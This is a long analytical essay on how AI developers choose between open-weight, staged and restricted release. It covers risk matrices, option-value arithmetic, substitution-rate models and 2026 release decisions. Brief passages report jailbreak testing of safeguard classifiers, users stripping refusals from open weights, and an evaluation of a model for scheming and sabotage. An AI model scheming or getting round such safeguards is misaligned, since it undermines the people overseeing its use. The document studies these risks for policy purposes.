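Changing a rating isn't always a mistake, as an earlier dispute over dangerous research shows. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. *Science* was considering Fouchier's paper, and *Nature* Kawaoka's.

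The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both. On 20 December 2011, the National Institutes of Health announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. This was a form of staged disclosure, since the government also planned to give the details to scientists who needed them.

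On 30 March 2012, after examining revised versions, the board supported full publication. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

The board changed its advice partly because it concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and because it had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had also clarified that his virus was less deadly to ferrets infected through the air than many people had believed. In the matrix's terms, severity and exploitability had fallen and the public benefit had risen. Another reason was that giving the details only to selected scientists had proved difficult.

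Unlike the board, the CVSS raters changed their answers without learning anything new about the flaws. The board's reversal is therefore weak evidence that its ratings were unreliable. The 12-to-6 vote is stronger evidence, because the 18 experts disagreed about the same paper at the same meeting. They may have disagreed about the facts or about how much risk was acceptable, and the vote doesn't show which.

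A committee's ratings also depend on what it hears. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers in a way that favoured publication. If he was right, a better rating scale would not have corrected that bias.

### The case for using a matrix anyway

Some defenders of risk matrices accept nearly all of this criticism. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) accepts Cox's points but argues that most of the flaws matter only when people use a matrix on its own. He values matrices because they start useful discussions, keep meetings focused and help people set priorities when there is little data. Talbot helped build a commercial risk-assessment platform, so he has an interest in the subject, but his advice is sensible. He wants users to define each risk by the event, who or what causes it, what is at stake and the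 consequence. "Cyberattack" is too vague to rate, but a committee could rate "a criminal gang uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers for a week".

He also gives a hypothetical example of how discussion improves a rating. Staff assessing the risk that someone will slip in the office kitchen call it unlikely, then check the incident reports and find more than seven slips in ten years. The improvement comes mostly from the incident reports, but having to choose a rating gave the staff a reason to check them.

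*The risk matrix approach* (Lemmens, Lopes van Balen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Dutch obstetric professionals used a matrix while writing new guidelines. They had agreed beforehand that a non-invasive treatment should lower risk by two categories to be worth introducing. One proposal was to give all pregnant women calcium to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Calcium was estimated to cut cases from 6.5% to 4.8% of women. That lowered the risk score from 8 to 6, still in the "moderate" category, so the treatment failed the test. The group recommended it anyway because it was safe, cheap and well tolerated.

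Lemmens and colleagues conclude that the matrix structured the discussion, though they had no comparison group that worked without one. The decision seems reasonable, since the categories did not show a fall of about a quarter in the number of cases. But the same freedom to override the matrix would let an AI company release a model that failed the company's own test. A committee that departs from the recommendation should therefore write down why. Without the bird flu board's stated reasons, it would be much harder to tell whether its members had learned something or given in to pressure.

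The defence based on scarce data is weaker. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, objects that sorting experts' guesses into categories doesn't make them more reliable. He would ask the experts to help build a numerical model instead. For earthquake damage, for example, geologists would estimate how often earthquakes happen and how strong they are, and engineers and insurers would estimate the damage at each strength. A computer could then simulate 20 years many times and show the range of possible costs.

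Simulation works well for earthquakes because there are long records of them. There are no such records of people using a new model to make a biological weapon, so a simulation would rest largely on guesses. Wall argues from theory and a made-up example, so he doesn't show that organisations make better decisions with numbers. Cox had also found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

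Numbers still have a clear advantage when the estimates are reasonably good. The matrix ranked Models A and B wrongly even though the committee knew the exact damage and probability. With numbers, the committee would have ranked them correctly even if it had halved A's expected harm to $4.9 million and doubled B's to $2.4 million. Errors of a factor of three in those directions would have reversed the order. Estimates of fraud losses might well be accurate enough to avoid such a reversal. Estimates of the chance of an engineered pandemic could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, in which case ranking two models with numbers may be no more reliable than ranking them with words.

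Even then, numbers make disagreements easier to find. Two members who both rate a pandemic "unlikely" may think they agree when one means 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 10,000. If they write down their figures, they can see that they disagree and discuss why.

The defenders' arguments therefore support using the four criteria as a list of questions, with numbers beside the ratings wherever someone can justify them. One of Wunder and colleagues' participants similarly liked CVSS's questions but not its scores. The bottom row of Malik and ul Haq's matrix, which turns the ratings into a recommended action, is harder to defend. Talbot insists that a matrix should support decisions and not make them, and Vatanpour and colleagues, who also want to keep risk matrices, warn against treating the output as the decision.

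## Uncertain ratings and irreversible release

A committee can rate a model carefully and still get one of the ratings wrong. Suppose each of the four ratings has an 80% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all four are right is only 41%:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

If errors in the four ratings were independent, the committee would have to be about 95% sure of each rating to get all four right 80% of the time. In practice, the errors often have a common cause. A team that underestimates what a model can do will probably rate both severity and exploitability too low. If each rating has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how the errors are linked.

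A wrong rating doesn't always change the recommendation. Suppose a model is rated in the staging column on all four criteria, and each rating has a 10% chance of being one column too high and a 10% chance of being one too low. If the committee adds up points, there is a 92% chance that the correct ratings would also lead to staging. Under the worst-column rule, there is a 34% chance that they would lead to delay, because a single rating in the delay column is enough. The matrix's output is "staged release" under both rules, and it doesn't show how likely that recommendation is to be wrong.

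A "medium" rating can also reflect very different beliefs about harm. One committee might be confident that misuse would do about $50 million of damage. Another might think it equally likely that misuse would do almost no damage or $10 billion, and choose "medium" as a compromise. The second committee expects average damage of about $5 billion, 100 times what the first expects, so it is much more important for the second to choose a release it can reverse.

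### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) set out how this kind of doubt should affect a decision that nobody can undo. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Because a cleared forest can't be recovered, only preserving it this year leaves the planner a choice next year.

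Cost-benefit studies often replace an uncertain future with its average and then compare the options. Henry showed that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that he has used this method.

A simplified example in OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows what the method misses. Preserving a forest permanently is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be very valuable, perhaps because of its genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it now and developing it later is worth 140. A planner who waits to find out how valuable the forest is therefore gets either 320 or 140, instead of the 320 or 60 that comes from committing to permanent preservation at the start.

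The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, beyond what hosted access already provides. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and if it is, publishing the weights in either period would cause a harm of 150. The committee can publish now, or wait one period for a test that will show for certain whether the model is dangerous.

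Release now: 10 + 10 − (0.1 × 150) = 5

Wait for a perfect test: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit but avoids all the harm, so it is worth 4 more than releasing now. A committee that considered only "release now" (5) and "never release" (0) would have chosen to release now.

Real tests miss some dangerous models. Suppose the test catches only half of them. Then there is a 90% chance that the model is safe and passes, a 5% chance that it is dangerous and fails, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous and passes.

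Wait for the weak test: (0.9 × 10) + (0.05 × (10 − 150)) = 2

Releasing now is then the better choice. The two options are equally good when the test catches about 71% of dangerous models. If it catches fewer than about 36%, the committee shouldn't publish a model even if it passes, so waiting for the test gains nothing.

These figures assume that a safe model always passes. If the test wrongly fails one safe model in ten, the break-even detection rate rises to about 78%. Either error rate would be hard to measure for a real test of dangerous capabilities, because testers would need a set of models already known to be dangerous or safe once released.

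Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. A developer that delays release for six months out of caution, with no test planned and no defences in preparation, gives up the public benefit of openness for that period and will face the same choice at the end. A committee that recommends delay should therefore state what it expects to learn or change.

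The result is best established for all-or-nothing choices, and publishing a particular set of weights is close to one. Economists have disagreed about whether it also holds for choices of degree, such as how large a version to publish. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that the prospect of learning favours flexibility there too, apart from some special cases.

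Uncertainty can also be a reason to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, finds that greater uncertainty raises the value of both waiting and running a pilot with a limited downside. It doesn't change the value of deploying everything at once, which depends only on the average outcome. Hosted access is the obvious pilot for a developer, who can learn from real use and still withdraw the model.

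### Whom a delay holds back

The example assumed that nobody gets the capability while the committee waits. In practice, some people will find a substitute, and they may not be the ones the developer would choose. Commey built his welfare model around this problem. It compares four policies:

| Policy | Who gets the model |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Users whom the developer hosts or approves |
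| Defender-first window | Selected defenders now, and everyone later through safeguarded open weights |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone now, with default safeguards that users can remove |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone now, with few safeguards |

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for other ways to get the capability. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software.

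A group's substitution rate measures how quickly it obtains an adequate substitute while the developer restricts the model. The group might build or steal one, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a rival's release. The average wait in years is 1 divided by the rate. Commey starts with rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

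On average, restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if their substitution rate is higher. Commey discounts later years, so access from the first day onwards counts as 2.86 years. With his starting values, restriction leaves adversaries with 2.09 of those years and defenders with 1.90, so it takes more access from defenders than from the attackers it was meant to slow down.

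This doesn't mean that the developer should publish. The model also gives the chance that a group will still lack a substitute after a year, which roughly measures how much publication would help that group. The chance is 39% for sophisticated adversaries, 50% for defenders and close to 100% for petty criminals with no other route. Publication would therefore help defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it would help those petty criminals most.

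The size of the benefit matters as well as its timing. In one of Commey's examples, the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, but adversaries find substitutes four times as fast. After a year, publication still adds slightly more to the adversaries' expected capability than to the defenders' (0.68 against 0.61).

Nobody has measured these rates. The closest evidence is UK AISI's estimate that open models match closed ones in hacking after four to seven months. If an attacker's average wait were five and a half months, the substitution rate would be about 2.2, more than twice Commey's starting value. But an attacker who needs the newest abilities might wait longer, since even Kimi K3 was significantly behind the newest closed models at hacking. A rival's open release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, so it raises both rates. The difference between the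 two rates probably depends more on theft, money and the ability to put a new model to use.

### When removable safeguards are worth having

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip out any safeguards in open weights. The safeguards may still put off casual misusers, but they also get in the way of legitimate work. In the simpler version of his model, the value of including them is:

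(misuse deterred − defensive work lost − other benefits lost) ÷ discount rate + one-time loss avoided

The first three quantities are yearly, and safeguards are worth including when the result is above zero. Suppose casual misuse would do 10 units of harm a year and safeguards would deter 60% of it, preventing 6 units. They also make defenders 10% less productive at work worth 30 units a year, a loss of 3, and reduce other benefits by 1. The net gain is 2 units a year, or about 5.7 in total at Commey's discount rate of 0.35. If the safeguards made defenders 20% less productive, there would be a net loss of 1 unit a year, and the safeguards would be worth including only if they also prevented a one-time loss of more than about 2.9 units.

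Commey's starting value for the share of misuse deterred is 62%, but that number is doubtful. The real share could be much lower for a popular model, and it probably falls in the months after release as "uncensored" copies spread. A developer could roughly estimate it by comparing downloads of the original with downloads of altered versions, although most people who download an uncensored model mean no harm.

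### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window helps only if the selected defenders put protection in place before two other things happen: adversaries find a substitute, and the public release arrives. Commey gives the probability as:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the adversaries' substitution rate, τ is the length of the window in years, and e is about 2.718. The first part is the chance that defenders beat the adversaries if the window never closes. The second part lowers that chance to account for the window's limited length.

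| Case | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | No closing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast defenders (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| Slow defenders (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

If defenders take about five months on average and adversaries take just over a year, a one-year window usually works. If defenders take two years and adversaries take three months, the window fails about nine times in ten, and extending it makes almost no difference. Paying to help defenders install patches would do more good there than extra months of secrecy.

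If adversaries instead found a substitute after five and a half months on average, fast defenders' chance of success in a one-year window would fall from 70% to about 53%. Even 53% may be optimistic, because the formula describes a single representative deployment and leaves out leaks from the selected defenders and patches that don't work.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more confident about giving defenders a head start. They model a race between an attacker and a defender over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the published patch. If both receive the same model on the same day, the attacker keeps the advantage of having fewer steps, and if neither receives it, both stay a generation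 behind. Giving it to the defender first did better than either option across the range of capability estimates they tried.

Those estimates came from a panel of language models, so they are a weak basis for choosing a real window. The bigger difference from Commey's model is that the attacker in this one stays a generation behind until the public release. Commey allows the attacker to find a substitute during the window, which ruins the head start in his second case. Landolt and colleagues make a good argument for the order of access, but Commey's formula is more useful for deciding whether a particular window is long enough.

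Commey recommends tying the disclosure window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. A fixed date is easier to announce, but it can arrive before anyone has installed a patch.

### Results from 2,048 sets of assumptions

With Commey's starting values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. It scores −1.067 on his welfare scale, where higher is better, compared with −1.112 for safeguarded open weights, −1.459 for controlled access and −1.955 for minimally restricted weights. The first two scores are close, and the best window is near the two-year maximum he allowed, so he warns against treating its length as a recommendation.

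He then varied 13 inputs together across chosen ranges, in 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. The defender-first window beat the next policy by less than 0.01 in 118 of its 642 wins.

The shares depend heavily on the ranges. Controlled access came first in only 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges, but in 32.3% when he widened them, close to the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights. Someone arguing for or against openness could get a convenient percentage by changing only the ranges.

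Casual misuse affected the results more than the speed of adversary substitution did. Controlled access came out ahead in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. Controlled access's share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of adversary substitution to 12.9% in the fastest. An argument that "the Chinese will have it in six months anyway" therefore leaves out casual misuse, the input with the larger effect.

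These inputs are all illustrative. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including both substitution times, the time from access to working protection, and the harm done by people who could cause it only with an open release.

The ranges also leave out the most worrying models. Even in the widest set, the one-time loss from publishing safeguarded weights never exceeds 0.9, while casual misuse can cause a loss of up to 1.8 in a single year. Those values might fit a model that is good at fraud and moderately good at hacking. A model that could help to start a pandemic would have a one-time loss far outside the range, so the 43.6% figure is not evidence in favour of publishing it. Commey acknowledges that a large enough loss makes controlled access better than open release, however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

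### Precaution and the cost of needless delay

The precautionary argument is that a developer unsure whether a release would be catastrophic should hold back until it has good evidence of safety. In Seger and colleagues' version, the reason is that an open release has no "undo" function if serious harm follows. They conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to open "at least initially", but may become safe to open as society's defences improve.

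The worked example supports this moderate position, because waiting was worth more than release even though release had a positive expected value. A stricter rule that nobody may publish until the developer has proved a model safe is harder to defend. The delay would never end, and the example gives no reason to keep waiting once the committee has nothing more to learn.

Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where waiting for better science avoids spending on unnecessary controls but allows more warming. Withholding a model that finds software flaws could similarly leave a hospital open to an attack that release would have prevented. The committee then risks an irreversible loss whether it releases the model or waits, so uncertainty alone is not enough reason to wait.

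Another objection is that some harms appear only when people use a technology, so waiting would not reveal them. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, contrasts learning through use with "lab learning", in which knowledge improves with time whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Suppose a technology brings 10 per period and has a 30% chance of also doing 40 of damage per period. Using it for one period is worth 10 − 12 = −2 on average, which looks like a reason to refuse. But suppose a period of full use would reveal whether it is harmful. Ignoring discounting, the value over two periods in Gans's set-up depends on whether a regulator can then withdraw it:

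If it can be withdrawn: −2 + (0.7 × 10) = 5

If it can't: −2 + (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × (10 − 40)) = −4

Gans therefore makes a good case for trying out hosted models early, but a much weaker one for publishing weights to see what happens. Hosted use can't show what people would do with an unmonitored copy without safeguards. Testing a deliberately altered version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, provides some of the missing information. Publishing a weaker version first provides some more, though this is also an irreversible step, if a smaller one.

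Other economists also favour gradual steps. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from using a technology and from the passage of time. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a technology can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this approach gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how a company learns or how much it discounts harm to others.

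A speed limit is hard to apply to model weights, because after a single upload people can make as many copies as they want. The limit would have to apply before the upload, perhaps to the number of people using a hosted version, or to how much more capable each open version may be than the last.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also discuss a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They call it premature in hindsight, since stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. What people learned is the stronger reason, because a lack of disaster is weak evidence that caution was unnecessary. In the worked example, immediate release turns out well 90% of the time, yet waiting for a good test is still the better decision. They were also writing in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's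 models broke into Hugging Face.

Caution can also serve a developer's own interests. Commey points out that controlled access brings in subscriptions and usage data whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a company may restrict a model for longer than the public would want. This is a good reason to require developers to say in advance what would end the restriction.

### Ranges, sensitivity checks and events that reopen a decision

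Ranges can also help a committee decide whether to wait. Suppose the committee in the worked example can say only that the chance of danger is between 5% and 15%.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait for a perfect test | Wait for a test that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.5 | 6 |
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 15% | −2.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

The last figure is 0 because the committee would keep the model closed even if it passed the weak test. With a perfect test, waiting is worth about the same across the range, while the value of releasing now falls from 12.5 to −2.5. Waiting is worth 3 less than releasing now if the true chance is 5%, but 11 more if it is 15%. A committee that can't narrow the range therefore has a good reason to wait if the test is strong. With the weak test, releasing now is better at both 5% and 10%, so improving the test may be more useful than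 arguing about the odds.

A sensitivity check shows which estimates would change the recommendation if they were wrong. The committee can move each rating in the matrix one column in each direction and look up the result. If raising exploitability changes "staged release" to "delay" and no other change alters the recommendation, the next month of testing should focus on exploitability. The committee should also move two ratings together where one mistake could affect both, such as underestimating the model's capabilities. If the recommendation stays the same in every case, further testing is less urgent. If it changes easily, the committee should choose the option it can reverse.

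The check has to include the committee's own assumptions, such as the combination rule and the limits of each range. Commey's results changed as much when he widened his ranges as when he varied some of the inputs within them.

Finally, the committee should write down which events would make it reconsider. Commey suggests four, each of which would prompt a review without waiting for the next generation of models:

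| Event | What the committee should reconsider |
|---|---|
| A foreign developer publishes new weights | Whether withholding still delays anyone, and the risk a release would add |
| The cost of running models falls sharply | How many more people could misuse an open copy |
| Users are found to be removing safeguards | How much casual misuse the safeguards still deter |
| Promised defences are not in place | Whether to extend a defender-first window or postpone publication |

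An event works best as a trigger if outsiders can check it. They can check whether 90% of the listed hospitals have installed the patch, but a condition such as "when defences have improved" leaves the decision to the developer. Someone should also be responsible for watching for each event, since a developer that has moved on to its next model has little reason to look.

Reviews are far more useful before publication than after it, because the developer cannot withdraw a published model. The committee should therefore decide which events trigger a review while the model is still hosted, and allow publication only after a period in which none of the adverse events has occurred.

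## Developers' release rules and decisions compared with the matrix

Several developers have written rules for choosing a type of release based on a judgement about risk. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI is the most like the matrix. It sorts open-weight models into green, yellow and red zones.

### Four dimensions and three zones

Tse and colleagues choose a zone by considering four dimensions together:

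- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and who can oversee them.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, human error and the model's own misbehaviour.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do after a well-resourced team has altered it.
- **Societal resilience:** how much of that harm society can absorb.

Tse and colleagues weigh severity, exploitability and mitigation against the public benefit of openness in one overall judgement. They give no scores or formula, so their framework, like the matrix, has no rule for combining the dimensions. They also say an open model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one, but don't say how much lower.

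| Zone | Judgement | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that someone has maliciously retrained | Full open weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms add safeguards | Staged release, vetted or gated access, or an API while the developer assesses the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example on biological or cyber harm | None until the developer has re-evaluated the model |

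The green zone is stricter than the matrix's full-release column because it covers the most harmful altered version of a model as well as the original. The yellow zone is less strict because it allows controlled downloads for approved users, and one leak like LLaMA's would make the weights public.

The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks. This saves effort, but closed models are a poor baseline because an open model a year behind them could still be the first with a dangerous skill whose use nobody can monitor or switch off.

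The framework covers much the same ground as the matrix but divides it differently:

| Matrix criterion | Where the framework covers it | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Red lines for each kind of harm | Crossing one line is enough to stop a release |
| Exploitability | Threat source, deployment environment and enabling capability | Assumes attackers have altered the model, and includes accidents |
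| Mitigation availability | Societal resilience and the durability of safeguards | Discounts defences that publication would remove |
| Public benefit of openness | No dimension of its own | Affects the choice between forms of release, but not the zone |

The most important difference is how the matrix and the framework treat public benefit. If a committee using the matrix adds up points, high public benefit can move a catastrophic, easily misused model from delay to staging by changing its scores from 2-2-1-1 to 2-2-1-0. Under the framework, a red-zone model stays closed however useful it is. Some benefits still count indirectly, because an open model that helps defenders makes society more resilient, but being good at translation does not count in this way.

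The framework is also more specific about when to reassess a model. Under it, developers should retest the affected parts whenever they materially change the model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release, whereas Malik and ul Haq recommend only periodic review.

### Meta's rule for each risk level

Meta ties release more directly to a rating. Version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework assigns each model one of three levels, based on its risk before safeguards.

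| Level | Meaning | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any of Meta's catastrophic scenarios | Deploys it |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploys it only after showing that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Further development could contribute to a scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Restricts access to the weights, and continues development only if the risk is acceptable |

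For cybersecurity, Meta has decided in advance which test results lead to which rating. The model first gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking puzzles. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category is rated moderate or lower. One that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional high rating, and Meta won't deploy it until it has taken harder tests. The high rating becomes final if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms. The matrix has nothing this specific, so its users have more room to argue for the rating they want.

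Meta also rates each planned form of release separately. For open weights, it assumes that attackers can retrain the model, and it trains the model in the dangerous field to estimate how capable an altered copy could become. Meta could therefore rate the same model as moderate if it is released through an API and high if it is released as open weights.

Meta's baseline also differs from the matrix's. Meta counts a scenario only if nobody could already carry it out without general-purpose AI. It compares each model with similar ones for context, but a rival's dangerous open model doesn't make Meta's own model count as less dangerous. This helps prevent a series of releases, each slightly riskier than the last, from adding up to a large increase in risk.

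The standard for safeguards looks weaker. As an illustration, Meta says it would require safe responses to at least 80% of requests on a test about biological weapons, and to at least 40% when testers use typical attacks. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of being blocked, an attacker would get an answer within three tries about 94% of the time. Meta says it may raise these figures for riskier models, but neither figure means much for open weights.

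Meta will have to apply these rules to a current model. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model when it announced the plan in August. The plan still stood in September, but Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of the newer version 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta has already rated one version of Muse Spark as high-risk without safeguards. If 1.2 gets the same rating, the company will need safeguards that survive retraining, and outside testers have broken every such defence so far. Meta's framework requires an updated risk report when a closed model becomes open, so outsiders should be able to see how the company deals with this problem.

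### Three models with similar ratings and different releases

Three decisions from 2026 show how the matrix compares with what developers do. The ratings below are based on what each developer has disclosed and assume that it would publish the weights. As before, "low" mitigation availability means poor defences.

| Model | Severity | Exploitability | Mitigation availability | Public benefit | Sum of points | Actual decision |
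|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | High | High | Medium | Medium | 6: delay | Selected defenders only |
| Inkling | Medium | High | Low to medium | Medium | 5 or 6: staged or delay | Open weights |
| GLM-5.3 | Medium to high | High | Medium | Medium | 5 or 6: staged or delay | Vetted partners, then an API, then open weights |

The totals are almost the same, but the developers made three different choices. The worst-column rule would delay all three models. The four ratings therefore leave out most of what made the decisions differ.

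### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

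Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), stated that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. That supports high ratings for severity and exploitability. Mitigation was medium because patches and better safeguards were on the way. A medium rating for public benefit seems fair. Publishing the weights would have helped the many defenders outside the programme, but they also benefit when the partners fix widely used software.

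Under the matrix, a developer should delay release until defences exist. Anthropic did delay general access, but it had to give some users the model so that defences could be created. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The matrix rates mitigation as it stands on the day of the decision, so it doesn't account for how a limited release would improve that rating.

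The promised defences have arrived slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. By 2 November, according to the count that Anthropic (2026) publishes for flaws of all severities, the total had grown:

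| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The figures exclude flaws that partners found in their own software, which the partners probably patched faster because they could fix the code themselves.

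Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls the programme a "fantastic PR move" and complains that Anthropic withheld details while almost nothing got patched. The complaint about patches has held up. The post also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's update cites a UK AISI finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, but this doesn't settle the question, because carrying out an attack is a different skill from finding flaws.

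On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, before the patches came out and 18 days after writing that no company had adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems watch for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5 and released it only to vetted users. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and failed, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos had recently written an exploit for a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes.

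This release makes sense if the committee rates each form of access separately, because the new filters protect only a hosted model. A single row of ratings for "the model" couldn't have led to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The US government's order interrupted access to both models three days later, and Anthropic has since restored it. The less guarded version remains restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the November 2026 successor as available only to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic had by then extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The defender-first window for the unfiltered capability has now lasted about eight months, with no announced end.

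### Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling and a smaller version in the summer of 2026. The company wants people to be able to adapt models to their own work, and worries that a few laboratories will otherwise control the technology. On safety, it argued that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open models. The company also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and found that they performed about as well as other open models on dangerous tasks.

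That last test was weaker than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Thinking Machines describes training the models to stop refusing, but doesn't mention training them to get better at biology or hacking, which an attacker could also do. Meta's framework requires this second kind of training before an open release, so the published Inkling study would not meet Meta's standard.

The evidence is also hard to turn into matrix ratings because nearly all of it compares Inkling with other models. If existing open models could already help someone do serious damage, Inkling could too, so "medium" severity is a guess. Exploitability is high because users can remove Inkling's refusals, as the company accepts. On mitigation, the company points out that defenders already face models at least as capable, but that doesn't show they can cope with them.

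A developer that follows the matrix would have staged or delayed the release. Thinking Machines released Inkling because withholding it would have prevented little harm, a reason the matrix has no row for. On the evidence given, its decision looks better than the matrix's recommendation. But Inkling is now part of the baseline for the next release. Thinking Machines seems aware of this. It says that finding a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities is important but insufficient, and that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

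The company's statement does not say what evidence should move a model from one stage of access to the next. It promised a fuller framework with conditions for stopping, and grants for outside safety research. Neither can change Inkling's release, but outsiders could use the stopping conditions to judge the next release.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing dual-use risks. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote.

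These ratings are based on little evidence. UK AISI judged in July that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was the most capable open model for hacking, so a severity rating of at least medium is reasonable. Exploitability is high, as it was for Inkling. The security partners may have prepared some defences. The added public benefit is probably moderate, since defenders could already use GLM-5.2.

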